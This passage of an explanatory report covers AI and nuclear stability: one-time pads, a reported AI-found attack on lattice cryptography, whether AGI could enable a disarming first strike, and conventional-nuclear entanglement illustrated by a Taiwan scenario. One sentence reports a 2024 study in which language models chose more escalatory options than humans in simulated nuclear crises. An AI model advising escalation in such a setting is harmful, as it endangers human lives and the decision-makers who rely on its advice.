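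Some links cannot be isolated, because submarines and mobile launchers may have to receive orders by radio. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes held by both sender and receiver. He offers this as an educated guess, writing that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make such links impenetrable. The case for one kind of code is firmer because it rests on mathematics.

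A one-time pad is a secret key that is truly random, at least as long as the message, and never used again. The letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25. To encrypt a message, the sender adds one number from the key, between 0 and 25, to each letter, going back to A after Z. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QXBM. If the key was 20, 23, 19, 19, the message was WAIT. If the key was 11, 15, 10, 8, it was FIRE. Every other four-letter message also matches exactly one key, and all 26^4 = 456,976 keys were equally likely. A computer that tries every key will therefore produce every possible four-letter message, and it can't determine which one was sent.

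Each possible message m had the same chance, 1 in 26^4, of producing the intercepted text c. Bayes's rule then gives P(m | c) = P(m), so the eavesdropper learns only the message's length from the text. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. A quantum computer or a superintelligence could do no better, because the intercepted text doesn't contain the information it would need.

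The guarantee holds only if users follow the rules exactly. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. American codebreakers in the Venona project read Soviet messages because Soviet services had reused pages of their pads. If a computer produces the key from a formula, an attacker can try to reconstruct the formula's starting point.

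Keeping a message secret also does not prove who sent it. A separate single-use code can help, because the chance of guessing ten random letters on the first try is about 1 in 141 trillion.

None of this prevents an enemy from jamming a radio, stealing the printed codes or corrupting the information leaders rely on to decide. Danzig points out that a president with about 30 minutes to answer an apparent attack depends on satellites and computer models, because nobody has seen the missiles take off. An attacker who could falsify that data would not need to break a code.

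### AI and cryptography

Most of the world's encryption has no such guarantee. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and in November 2026 AI made progress on some of them. These problems matter especially for public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without already sharing one. Quantum computers could eventually break the older public-key systems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved ML-KEM as a replacement for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The lattices they use have extra algebraic structure that makes the two systems efficient.

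On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on results found by an internal research version of its Claude model. According to Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The clearest account of the attack is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work before publication.

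The panel gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Ignoring the hidden constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the running time from 256^8 = 2^64 steps to 512^9 = 2^81 steps. If the running time grew as 2^n, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512 steps. Larger components therefore add much less protection against quantum attack than cryptographers had believed.

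NIST's standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, and the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That number has more than 300 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the standards' mathematics as only slightly weaker. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the number of operations needed to break the standards.

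The same work also helped defenders. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthen the case for using those lattices. The panel mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and are based on an OpenAI result. These also work only on structured lattices, and they take only slightly less than exponential time.

It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that by early December, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had joined the US National Security Agency in urging organisations to move quickly.

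Anthropic shared its findings with cryptographers two weeks before publishing them. A government that found a practical attack would more likely keep it secret and read its rivals' messages for as long as it could. That would be the kind of first-mover advantage Danzig describes, large until the victims changed their codes.

Breaking lattice-based cryptography would not necessarily give an attacker an advantage over nuclear forces. About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet services company, uses ML-KEM, a lattice-based method of establishing encryption keys, but the nuclear powers do not publish how they protect their launch orders. Reading an order would not stop it from arriving. Forging digital signatures would be more dangerous, because an attacker could pass off malicious software as a genuine update, though only on systems that trusted those signatures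 and that the attacker could reach. If launch orders were encrypted with one-time pads, there would be no lattice problem for an AI to solve. The weaknesses of one-time pads are practical, since someone has to produce the codes, deliver them to every submarine and launcher, and keep them secret.

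## Could AGI disarm a nuclear power or shield its owner from retaliation?

Because a cyberattack on nuclear command would probably only delay retaliation, an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or shoot them down in flight. James Fearon makes the most detailed argument in a RAND publication that AGI would not make this possible. His essay, in the September 2025 collection that RAND and Perry World House commissioned from Kreps and colleagues, gives his own judgement, not a RAND finding. The editors' introduction overstates his certainty by calling the difficulties "insurmountable obstacles". His analysis concludes only that AGI is "not likely" to give an attacker high confidence of success, though his closing section drops that qualification.

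### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

Fearon first argues that many things would have to go right, because an attacker must hit every weapon at nearly the same time, including any stored underground for the rival's bombers. AGI could help find these targets, but the strike would still depend on sensors, missiles and people carrying out thousands of tasks correctly. Replacing the people with machines would add hardware and software that could also fail.

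Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar almost completely, and that the ocean distorts and drowns out the little sound a modern submarine makes. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine several faint signals, such as sonar readings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and surface wakes that radar satellites may be able to detect. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps, but Winter-Levy doubts that there could be enough of them, because most have little endurance and some would have to work in waters that Russia or China guards.

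Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more optimistic about the sensors. He writes that in clear weather, satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres, and that drones could then follow them.

Mobile launchers are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training an AI system. The system would only have to find each truck's approximate location, because in most unclassified studies the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the truck might be. If a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour on open ground and the warhead arrives 20 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an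 area of about 314 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large. This is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving as a useful countermeasure, though it requires no advanced technology.

The defender can also move at random. Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. An AGI could not predict the choice because it would lack the detailed information needed about the toss. A launcher crew could choose its turns the same way, and after ten junctions there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes. But random turns don't hide the launcher from a satellite that can watch it continuously, so the crew also needs tunnels, netting, cloud or decoys.

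Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer. Engineers can test and correct a complicated air-traffic system while it runs, but an attacker can't do this with a disarming strike, which happens only once. AGI might produce better simulations of the strike, but they would rest on assumptions about things the rival hides, and nobody could tell beforehand whether the forecasts were good or badly misleading. So an attacker could have no sound reason to trust a plan even if it would work.

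An attacker could test some parts of the plan in peacetime. A navy can predict where a submarine will be and then check, and Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But even years of correct predictions about known submarines would not show that the attacker knew about them all, and no peacetime exercise could reproduce the simultaneous attack.

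### Is the search too hard for any computer?

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book on which Fearon relies, RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the more ambitious argument that combining data from many sensors into a complete picture of a rival's forces may be computationally intractable. This means that even the best possible computer could not finish in time. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a 2025 review of the book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University divides the argument into two parts.

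The data may be wrong because sensors break and enemies plant false information. Adding sensors helps only if the attacker knows which readings to believe, and more readings of the same doubtful quality can't show which ones are accurate.

The other part is the amount of calculation. Each new reading rules out some possible pictures of the battlefield, but the computer has to check it against all the other readings. Suppose one satellite photographs 20 identical trucks and another photographs 20 trucks an hour later. There are 20! ways to match the two sets, or about 2.4 billion billion. Efficient methods can find the best match without trying them all. But when the plausibility of a track depends on three or more sightings taken together, the general problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly.

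The qualification "every case" matters because NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and Lin accepts that a real commander might meet only easier ones. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is NP-hard in general.

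Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't rule out good approximate answers, but it doesn't guarantee them either. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximation is NP-hard for a general form of reasoning from uncertain evidence. For a first strike, it matters more which part of the answer is approximate. An attacker who knows a launcher's position to within a few kilometres can bombard the area. An attacker who has found 198 of 200 launchers also has a very good approximate answer, but can still lose two cities to the launchers it missed.

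A nuclear power can also make the attacker's problem harder if it keeps adding decoys and false signals. Lin points out that the defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can test these deceptions against a simulated attack.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know whether he would go as far as Geist. His caution is justified. Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt that any system could guarantee a complete picture against every possible deception, but it doesn't rule out a system that could find a particular country's launchers on a particular day.

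Geist and Alvin Moon extended this approach in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which offers a preliminary framework for using computational complexity and the laws of physics to identify limits that would apply to any AGI. The framework lets analysts examine a particular feat instead of arguing about intelligence in general. Greater intelligence will not make a plan feasible if it requires a signal to travel faster than light or an exact solution to every case of an NP-hard problem.

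A limit on solving a problem protects the defender only if the attacker can't avoid that problem. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very intelligent system is more likely to undermine the assumptions behind a limit than to break it. An AGI that couldn't locate a submarine from sonar might help its owner bribe someone who knew the patrol schedule. It might also help hide a tracking device in a launcher's spare parts.

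Geist expects AI to be at least as useful for hiding as for finding. According to Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, his "fog-of-war machines" are combinations of faked images, imitation signals, radar deception and physical objects that fool image-recognition systems. This fills in a term that secondary accounts of Mitre and Predd's paper list as a wonder weapon. In Geist's version the machines mainly protect retaliation, because a state that can no longer make its weapons physically safe can still confuse whoever is looking for them. Geist had been thinking along these lines for some time. In 2019 he and Marjory Blumenthal published an article called *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*

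His expectation that deception will win is a forecast, and the state with the best AI might be better at both deceiving and detecting deception. But the defender has the advantage that some of its methods, such as hanging netting over a road or building dummy trucks, are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

### Shooting down what is left

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit before coming down can change course unpredictably. Decoys multiply the objects a shield has to track. An attacker that feared an AGI might take over its missiles in flight could program them on isolated computers and have no contact with them after launch. Fearon admits this would be dangerous, since nobody could correct a mistake.

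Winter-Levy adds that decoys often cost much less than interceptors. An AI system to tell decoys from warheads would need training data on the rival's decoys, and the rival has every reason to hide that data or falsify it during missile tests. He puts the cost at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

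Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon suggests that smugglers could bring small devices into a country the way they bring in drugs, and that a state could hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. He also passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

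A submarine in a lake at home is a better deterrent than a bomb hidden in a rival's city. The submarine is out of reach of enemy ships and stays under its owner's control. The bomb could be stolen, and a government that found it would probably treat it as an act of war. It also deters the rival only if the rival suspects it exists. A state without usable missiles could still retaliate with smuggled bombs, but they would be a poor basis for a stable peace.

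### A partial strike and a partial shield

Fearon assesses a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence separately, but an attacker might combine a fairly good strike with a fairly good defence. As Pimpale points out, the stronger a country's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/200), or about 99.95 percent, against each launcher. That means failing about once in 1,900 attempts instead of once in 100.

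If the attacker also has a shield that stops 90 percent of the surviving warheads, the chance that any given warhead survives the strike and gets through the shield is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance that none of the 200 arrives is then 0.999^200, or about 82 percent. Neither the strike nor the shield is adequate alone. Without the strike, the same shield would let through 20 warheads on average.

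| Strike and shield | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strike alone (destroys 99% of launchers) | 2 | 13% |
| Shield alone (stops 90% of warheads) | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| Both | 0.2 | 82% |
| Both, but each launcher has four warheads | 0.8 | 50% |
| Both, but decoys reduce the strike's success to 90% | 2 | 13% |
| Both, but decoys reduce the strike to 90% and the shield to 50% | 10 | 0.004% |

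A real shield also has a limited number of interceptors, which makes a prior strike even more valuable. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. They could stop at most 44 of 200 warheads. If the United States faced only the two that would survive an average strike, it could fire 22 interceptors at each and would almost certainly destroy both, provided the interceptors failed independently. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

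Submarines change the result too, because each can carry many warheads. Suppose the defender also has four submarines at sea with 100 warheads each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all four is 81 percent, which lowers the chance that no warheads get through from 82 to about 67 percent. If one submarine escapes and fires everything, about ten of its warheads get through the shield.

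Shared failures make both complete success and catastrophe more likely. Suppose the 99 percent figure stays the same, but all 200 attacks on launchers either succeed together or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on one AI-generated map. The chance of destroying every launcher rises from 13 to 99 percent, but there is now a 1 percent chance that all 200 survive, in which case about 20 warheads would get through the shield. When failures are independent, the chance that more than ten launchers survive is less than one in 100,000. The average number of survivors is two in both cases, so the risk of catastrophe can't be judged from the average alone.

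This makes Fearon's objection about testing more important. A strike planned by one AI system would probably have many shared weaknesses, and the attacker could not measure them by testing the strike's parts separately. The attacker's leaders might believe that the chance of a shared failure was 1 percent when it was really 20 percent.

So Fearon is right that no method now in view could guarantee a perfect strike, but an attacker with a good shield does not need one. Even so, an 82 percent chance of success might not tempt anyone, because it leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one nuclear warhead arrives, and the defender could worsen the attacker's odds with more launchers and better decoys.

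### Could the defender keep up?

Pimpale thinks a defender with weaker AI might lose this contest on cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford to build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could add missiles. In a longer essay, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space and estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the whole capability.

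Pimpale's cost estimates need more support than he gives them. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he finds that research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. Production and launch make up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI reduced research and administration costs to zero, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they were. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production and launch costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale does expect savings there, because production includes engineers' work and suppliers' prices cover their own research.

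His illustration depends on an even larger fall in cost. The interceptor goes from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction, while the missile costs $1 million. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

Pimpale has a better argument about timing. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attack would therefore face mostly known targets and a few hidden ones. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach many targets in under ten minutes, and he thinks the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. Attacking by surprise would thus greatly reduce the search problem that Fearon and Geist describe.

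The defender can respond fairly simply by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers away from their garrisons. This costs money and wears out crews and equipment, but it doesn't require advanced AI. A peacetime attack is also the hardest kind to justify, because a leader would have to start a nuclear war with an untested plan and no immediate threat. Fearon thinks a premeditated attempt is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. In such a crisis, however, the defender would probably have already dispersed its forces.

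All of these countermeasures take time. Fearon says his arguments do not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. Winter-Levy puts more weight on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. If the advantage develops faster than the country can adapt, a window of vulnerability may open. A country can see its rival launching thousands of satellites or building a missile shield, and will usually have years to respond, but it may not notice that the rival has become much better at analysing data the rival already collects.

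Nikita Lalwani, his co-author, accepts that very rapid AI progress "could really change the calculus". The two still expect armed forces to need time to run tests and change their plans, even after a sudden breakthrough. They largely agree with Fearon about the technical obstacles but are less certain what would happen if AI progress outran the defender's response.

Fearon concedes that AGI could make a first strike more effective against nuclear forces as countries deploy them today. He expects the threatened countries to restore their ability to retaliate, but he warns that the resulting arms race could be dangerous as well as expensive. In the example above, doubling the defender's launchers to 400 would reduce the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 82 to 67 percent. The attacker would then have a reason to buy more weapons or interceptors, and the defender would have a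 reason to respond again.

The new forces might also be harder to control. Winter-Levy points out that launchers will have more accidents if they drive faster. Governments may communicate less with their forces so that a rival cannot intercept the messages, or allow junior commanders to launch in case the rival cuts off the leadership. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also predicts that countries that are less sure they could retaliate will adopt AI in more dangerous ways.

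Some such arrangements are decades old. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. These arrangements make killing a country's leaders much less useful to an attacker, but they also leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch.

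## How could AI in conventional war threaten nuclear forces?

A country can lose nuclear weapons in a war even if its enemy never tries to disarm it. Nuclear missiles often share bases, radars and radio links with conventional forces, and an enemy trying to win the conventional war has good reason to attack all three. Strategists call this overlap entanglement. AI that finds targets faster and suggests more of them could increase the losses until the country's leaders consider using nuclear weapons while they still have them.

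### Where the idea comes from

In his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war in Europe could weaken the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. NATO would hunt Soviet submarines and destroy Soviet air-defence radars, which are normal aims in a conventional war, but Soviet nuclear forces also relied on them. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts the book among the most important works on entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. In 2017 Caitlin Talmadge examined whether a war between the United States and China could create a similar danger. The overlap is sometimes deliberate. According to NSI (2021), a research company, governments were already placing nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War, for a variety of reasons.

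In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment extended the argument from weapons to the satellites, radars and command posts that support them. He points out that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these systems, even those in orbit or far from the fighting.

A country losing such systems may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and feel pressure to act early. Strategists already called this crisis instability. *Escalation through Entanglement* adds two mechanisms. In a "misinterpreted warning", the victim mistakes an attack with conventional aims for preparation for a nuclear one. In a "damage-limitation window", the victim expects to lose the sensors it would need to limit damage from a nuclear war, for example by guiding missile defences, and is tempted to act while it still has them.

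Acton gave an example of misinterpreted warning in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they also help missile defences in Europe by detecting conventional missiles. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences. To Washington, the attack would look like preparation for nuclear war.

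### How a conventional attack reaches nuclear forces

Closer links between conventional and nuclear command could create more such cases. The Pentagon is building a network called CJADC2 to connect its conventional forces and give commanders AI software that suggests responses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), one of the network's main aims is to integrate with nuclear command "where appropriate".

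AI could also help an enemy break into systems that support both conventional and nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies armaments and disarmament, imagines a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on such a system in space, to which the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Intrusions are easy to misread because a victim who finds an enemy program in a network may not know whether it is there to read messages or to block them during a nuclear attack.

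Some missiles, such as Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26, create a similar problem because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An image-recognition system may learn to find the launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show which warhead is inside. The attacker then has to either attack all the launchers or leave them alone while some of them fire conventional missiles at its bases. The attacker's own weapons can be just as ambiguous. SIPRI notes that the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships.

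Even a modest improvement in tracking could wear down a nuclear force over a few weeks. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear launchers mixed in with similar conventional ones, and an enemy aiming only at the conventional launchers destroys 1 percent of the remaining launchers of each kind every day. After 30 days, about 74 nuclear launchers are left (100 × 0.99^30). If AI raises the daily rate to 5 percent, only about 21 are left (100 × 0.95^30).

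The Arms Control Association says that an attacker needs continuous surveillance and an understanding of how crews usually behave in order to find mobile launchers reliably. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could provide the surveillance, and software that combines radar, satellite and electronic data could help with both. But a drone near a nuclear base will alarm its guards, who may not know whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb. A malfunctioning drone might also damage a nuclear launcher, which in a crisis could look like the start of a disarming attack.

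Decision-support software could worsen these problems by helping militaries choose targets faster. SIPRI thinks such systems are better at predicting where a ballistic missile will land than at working out what a government intends, and officers with little time may accept the software's advice without checking it. It also cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did in fictional nuclear crises. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weaker evidence of how current models would behave than of the need for militaries to test such software.

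### RAND's 2018 study

RAND was studying these problems well before it began its work on AGI. In May and June 2017 it held three workshops, of 15 to 19 people each, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three camps. "Complacents" thought the relevant tasks were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it barely worked, since a rival only has to believe that it works. "Subversionists" emphasised how easily an enemy could fool AI.

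In the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on making convincing fake data, disagreed, arguing that states could keep their launchers hidden because most machine-learning methods are inherently open to deception. Neither discipline had a settled view.

Geist and Lohn also used an earlier RAND model to estimate how many warheads an attacker would need to hit launchers that keep moving during a missile's flight. In the model, if the flight takes ten minutes, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher, and therefore 300 or 500 to cover 100 launchers. But one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby could be enough for each launcher, and with a flight time of a few minutes, even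 conventional weapons might be enough.

Better AI matters most to an attacker that already has weapons close to the defender's mobile launchers. Moving them there in peacetime would be conspicuous, but a conventional war brings aircraft, drones and short-range missiles near the launchers for other reasons. The defender may then conclude that it has to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree not to deploy such aircraft, drones and missiles within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. Such an agreement would help in peacetime and early in a crisis, but it would probably not survive the start of fighting.

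In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear attacks on Soviet mobile missiles, but the technology was not good enough. Geist and Lohn worried that later systems might work just well enough to make a rival nervous. They thought a capability that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already did.

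### What CNAS found in *Averting AI Armageddon*

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) is a broader guide for non-specialist policymakers. One of its four authors, Colin Kahl, was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden. The report brings together existing research on AI and nuclear weapons, so it is more useful for classifying the risks than for estimating how likely they are.

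CNAS divides the risks into three categories. One is nuclear command and control, which includes the use of AI to warn of an attack, advise leaders and pass on their orders. Another is the structure of the nuclear balance, which covers the forces themselves and whether they would survive an attack. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a summary of the report, describes this category more loosely as broader challenges to strategic stability. The third is entanglement between nuclear forces and conventional systems that use AI. These categories can overlap in a real war. For example, an AI-guided conventional attack on a radar might weaken nuclear warning and make missiles easier to destroy.

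According to CNAS, the danger of a particular use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours offence or defence.

A false alarm in 1983 best shows why the human role matters. A Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was malfunctioning and did not report an attack. A future officer might be less willing to overrule a system that is usually right. Geist and Lohn write that Soviet leaders apparently rejected a fully automatic version of the Perimeter retaliation system in favour of one that passed launch authority to human commanders in the field.

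An AI system that everything else depends on is a single point of failure. Two warning systems that rely on the same AI model can fail together, just as launch-order channels can if they share a faulty component. If both systems wrongly reported an attack, leaders would mistake the second report for confirmation of the first.

The balance between offence and defence depends on whether AI helps more with finding launchers or hiding them, and more with breaking into networks or protecting them. AI might favour defence in one area and offence in the other, for example by making command networks safer but mobile launchers easier to find.

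CNAS thinks the nuclear order has changed mainly because China's arsenal is becoming larger and more sophisticated. A system once led by the United States and Russia now has three major powers and is more volatile. SIPRI, drawing on the CNAS report, adds that China's build-up probably stems partly from worries that American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous, could threaten its deterrent. If so, entanglement has already affected the size of a nuclear arsenal in peacetime. Beijing does not explain its build-up this way in public. According to the Arms Control Association, China says in an official paper that it is improving its early warning, rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces, and blames Washington for blurring the line between missile defence and offensive weapons.

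CNAS finds that Russia is modernising its nuclear forces and bringing AI into its armed forces while its relations with Washington worsen and its coordination with Beijing grows. These trends make any agreement on AI and nuclear risk harder to reach. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia's fear of American technology had already influenced its choice of weapons. Russian leaders once expected mobile missiles to be safe from attack, but later reinvested in large missiles in silos, which are easy to find and may have to be launched while an attack is still under way. The Poseidon torpedo is another attempt to ensure that Russia could retaliate.

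CNAS recommends that the United States include AI in its reviews of the nuclear arsenal and set precise criteria for when humans must take part in nuclear-related processes. Such criteria would go further than a promise to keep a human "in the loop". It also recommends AI-enabled defences for computer networks and satellites, so that enemies have less reason to attack them, and closer consultation with allies who depend on American nuclear protection. CNAS supports talks with China and Russia about avoiding and managing crises, but expects the talks to be difficult.

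### From a conventional strike to a nuclear decision

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and Chinese conventional missiles are hitting American air bases in Japan and Guam. The United States decides to attack the missile launchers and their supporting radars and communications sites, but the president forbids attacks on China's nuclear forces. The numbers that follow are invented.

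Suppose five staff officers each spend 12 hours a day checking proposed targets for links to nuclear forces. With 300 targets a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If the planning staff uses AI to propose 3,000 a day, they have 72 seconds for each. One target is a communications site that also carries orders to nuclear missile units, but the software's data lists it as purely conventional, and the officer checking it has no time to discover the error. The Arms Control Association warns of this kind of mistake, and thinks it would be more likely if both the planning software and the weapons were partly autonomous.

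American missiles destroy the site on the first night. Drones then spend ten days looking for conventional launchers. China's 100 nuclear launchers look much the same, and it loses 5 percent of the remaining ones each day, leaving about 60. China's leaders see their nuclear launchers disappearing, a link to the surviving ones gone, and drones flying over them. They can't see the American target list or the president's order, so at this stage they might not be able to tell these attacks from a deliberate campaign to disarm them.

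China's leaders would have options between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war. SIPRI notes that China normally stores its warheads separately from its launchers, so its leaders might first order crews to collect the warheads and scatter, which would protect the weapons. But American satellites would detect the warheads leaving storage, and officers in Washington would know that the launchers would be harder to destroy the next day. Some might recommend the deliberate disarming strike that the president had ruled out at the start of the war.

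China's leaders must then decide whether to use a nuclear weapon first. Let p be their estimate of the probability that the United States is about to destroy their remaining nuclear forces. If they wait, they suffer a loss L if the attack comes and lose nothing more if it doesn't. If they use nuclear weapons first, they suffer a loss R from whatever follows. Using nuclear weapons first looks better only if p × L is greater than R, or equivalently, if p is greater than R/L.

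If L is 100, R might be 95 for an all-out nuclear attack on the United States, because it would bring devastating retaliation. China's leaders would then have to be more than 95 percent sure that they were about to be disarmed before launching one. For a single weapon used against a remote base to shock Washington into stopping, R might be 30, so the threshold would be only 30 percent. If they believed that enough of their submarines would survive any attack, waiting would be less dangerous and L would be lower. An L of 50 would raise the threshold for limited use to 60 percent.

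"Use it or lose it" is therefore a poor reason to launch everything, but it may be a stronger one for using a single weapon as a warning. The model assumes that leaders can estimate these consequences under great pressure, and its result would change if they expected a single explosion to provoke a full American attack. China has also declared that it won't use nuclear weapons first, and it may require a collective decision to use them, which would give more people a chance to object.

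The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, explored a similar war in an October 2025 exercise called *TIDALWAVE II: Azure Dragon*. The 15 players included academics, military officers and congressional staff. The main conclusion was that intense conventional fighting over Taiwan could lead to a limited nuclear war, though nuclear use in the region would not automatically lead to a wider exchange. Heritage's later AI simulations produced similar results, but they add little independent support because they were based on the exercise's findings. The exercise makes this kind of escalation more believable but doesn't show how often it would happen.

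### Danger without dominance

This crisis does not require AGI. CNAS lists the relevant military uses of AI as classifying data such as images, analyzing and predicting, generating content such as text, and controlling autonomous machines. A country can add these to its existing forces one at a time, so there may be no breakthrough for a rival to detect and no single moment when a wonder weapon arrives.

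Destroying part of an enemy's nuclear force does not give the attacker a decisive advantage. An attacker that has destroyed 40 of 100 nuclear launchers has frightened its enemy but still faces retaliation from the other 60. Fearon's arguments against a successful disarming strike offer little reassurance, because the danger comes from an attack that fails to disarm the enemy.

Promises to keep humans in control would not prevent it either. In November 2024, War on the Rocks reports, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In the crisis over Taiwan, humans make every nuclear decision, but they do so after AI has helped destroy their forces and left them less time to think. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will hand launch decisions to machines, but argues that arms racing, miscalculation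 and the speed of machines could already be making people more likely to start a nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) criticizes international discussion for concentrating on AI in nuclear command, when entanglement is arguably more worrying.

The war in Ukraine is the best available test, and it is partly reassuring. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to attack Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar site. Writers on entanglement worry most about attacks on these kinds of targets, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In 2024, however, it revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use.

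But Russia had less to fear than China would in a war with the United States. Russia has many other nuclear weapons on submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up an attack with. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, and is more concerned about smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Losing the same number of launchers matters much more to a country that has only a few dozen.

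### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

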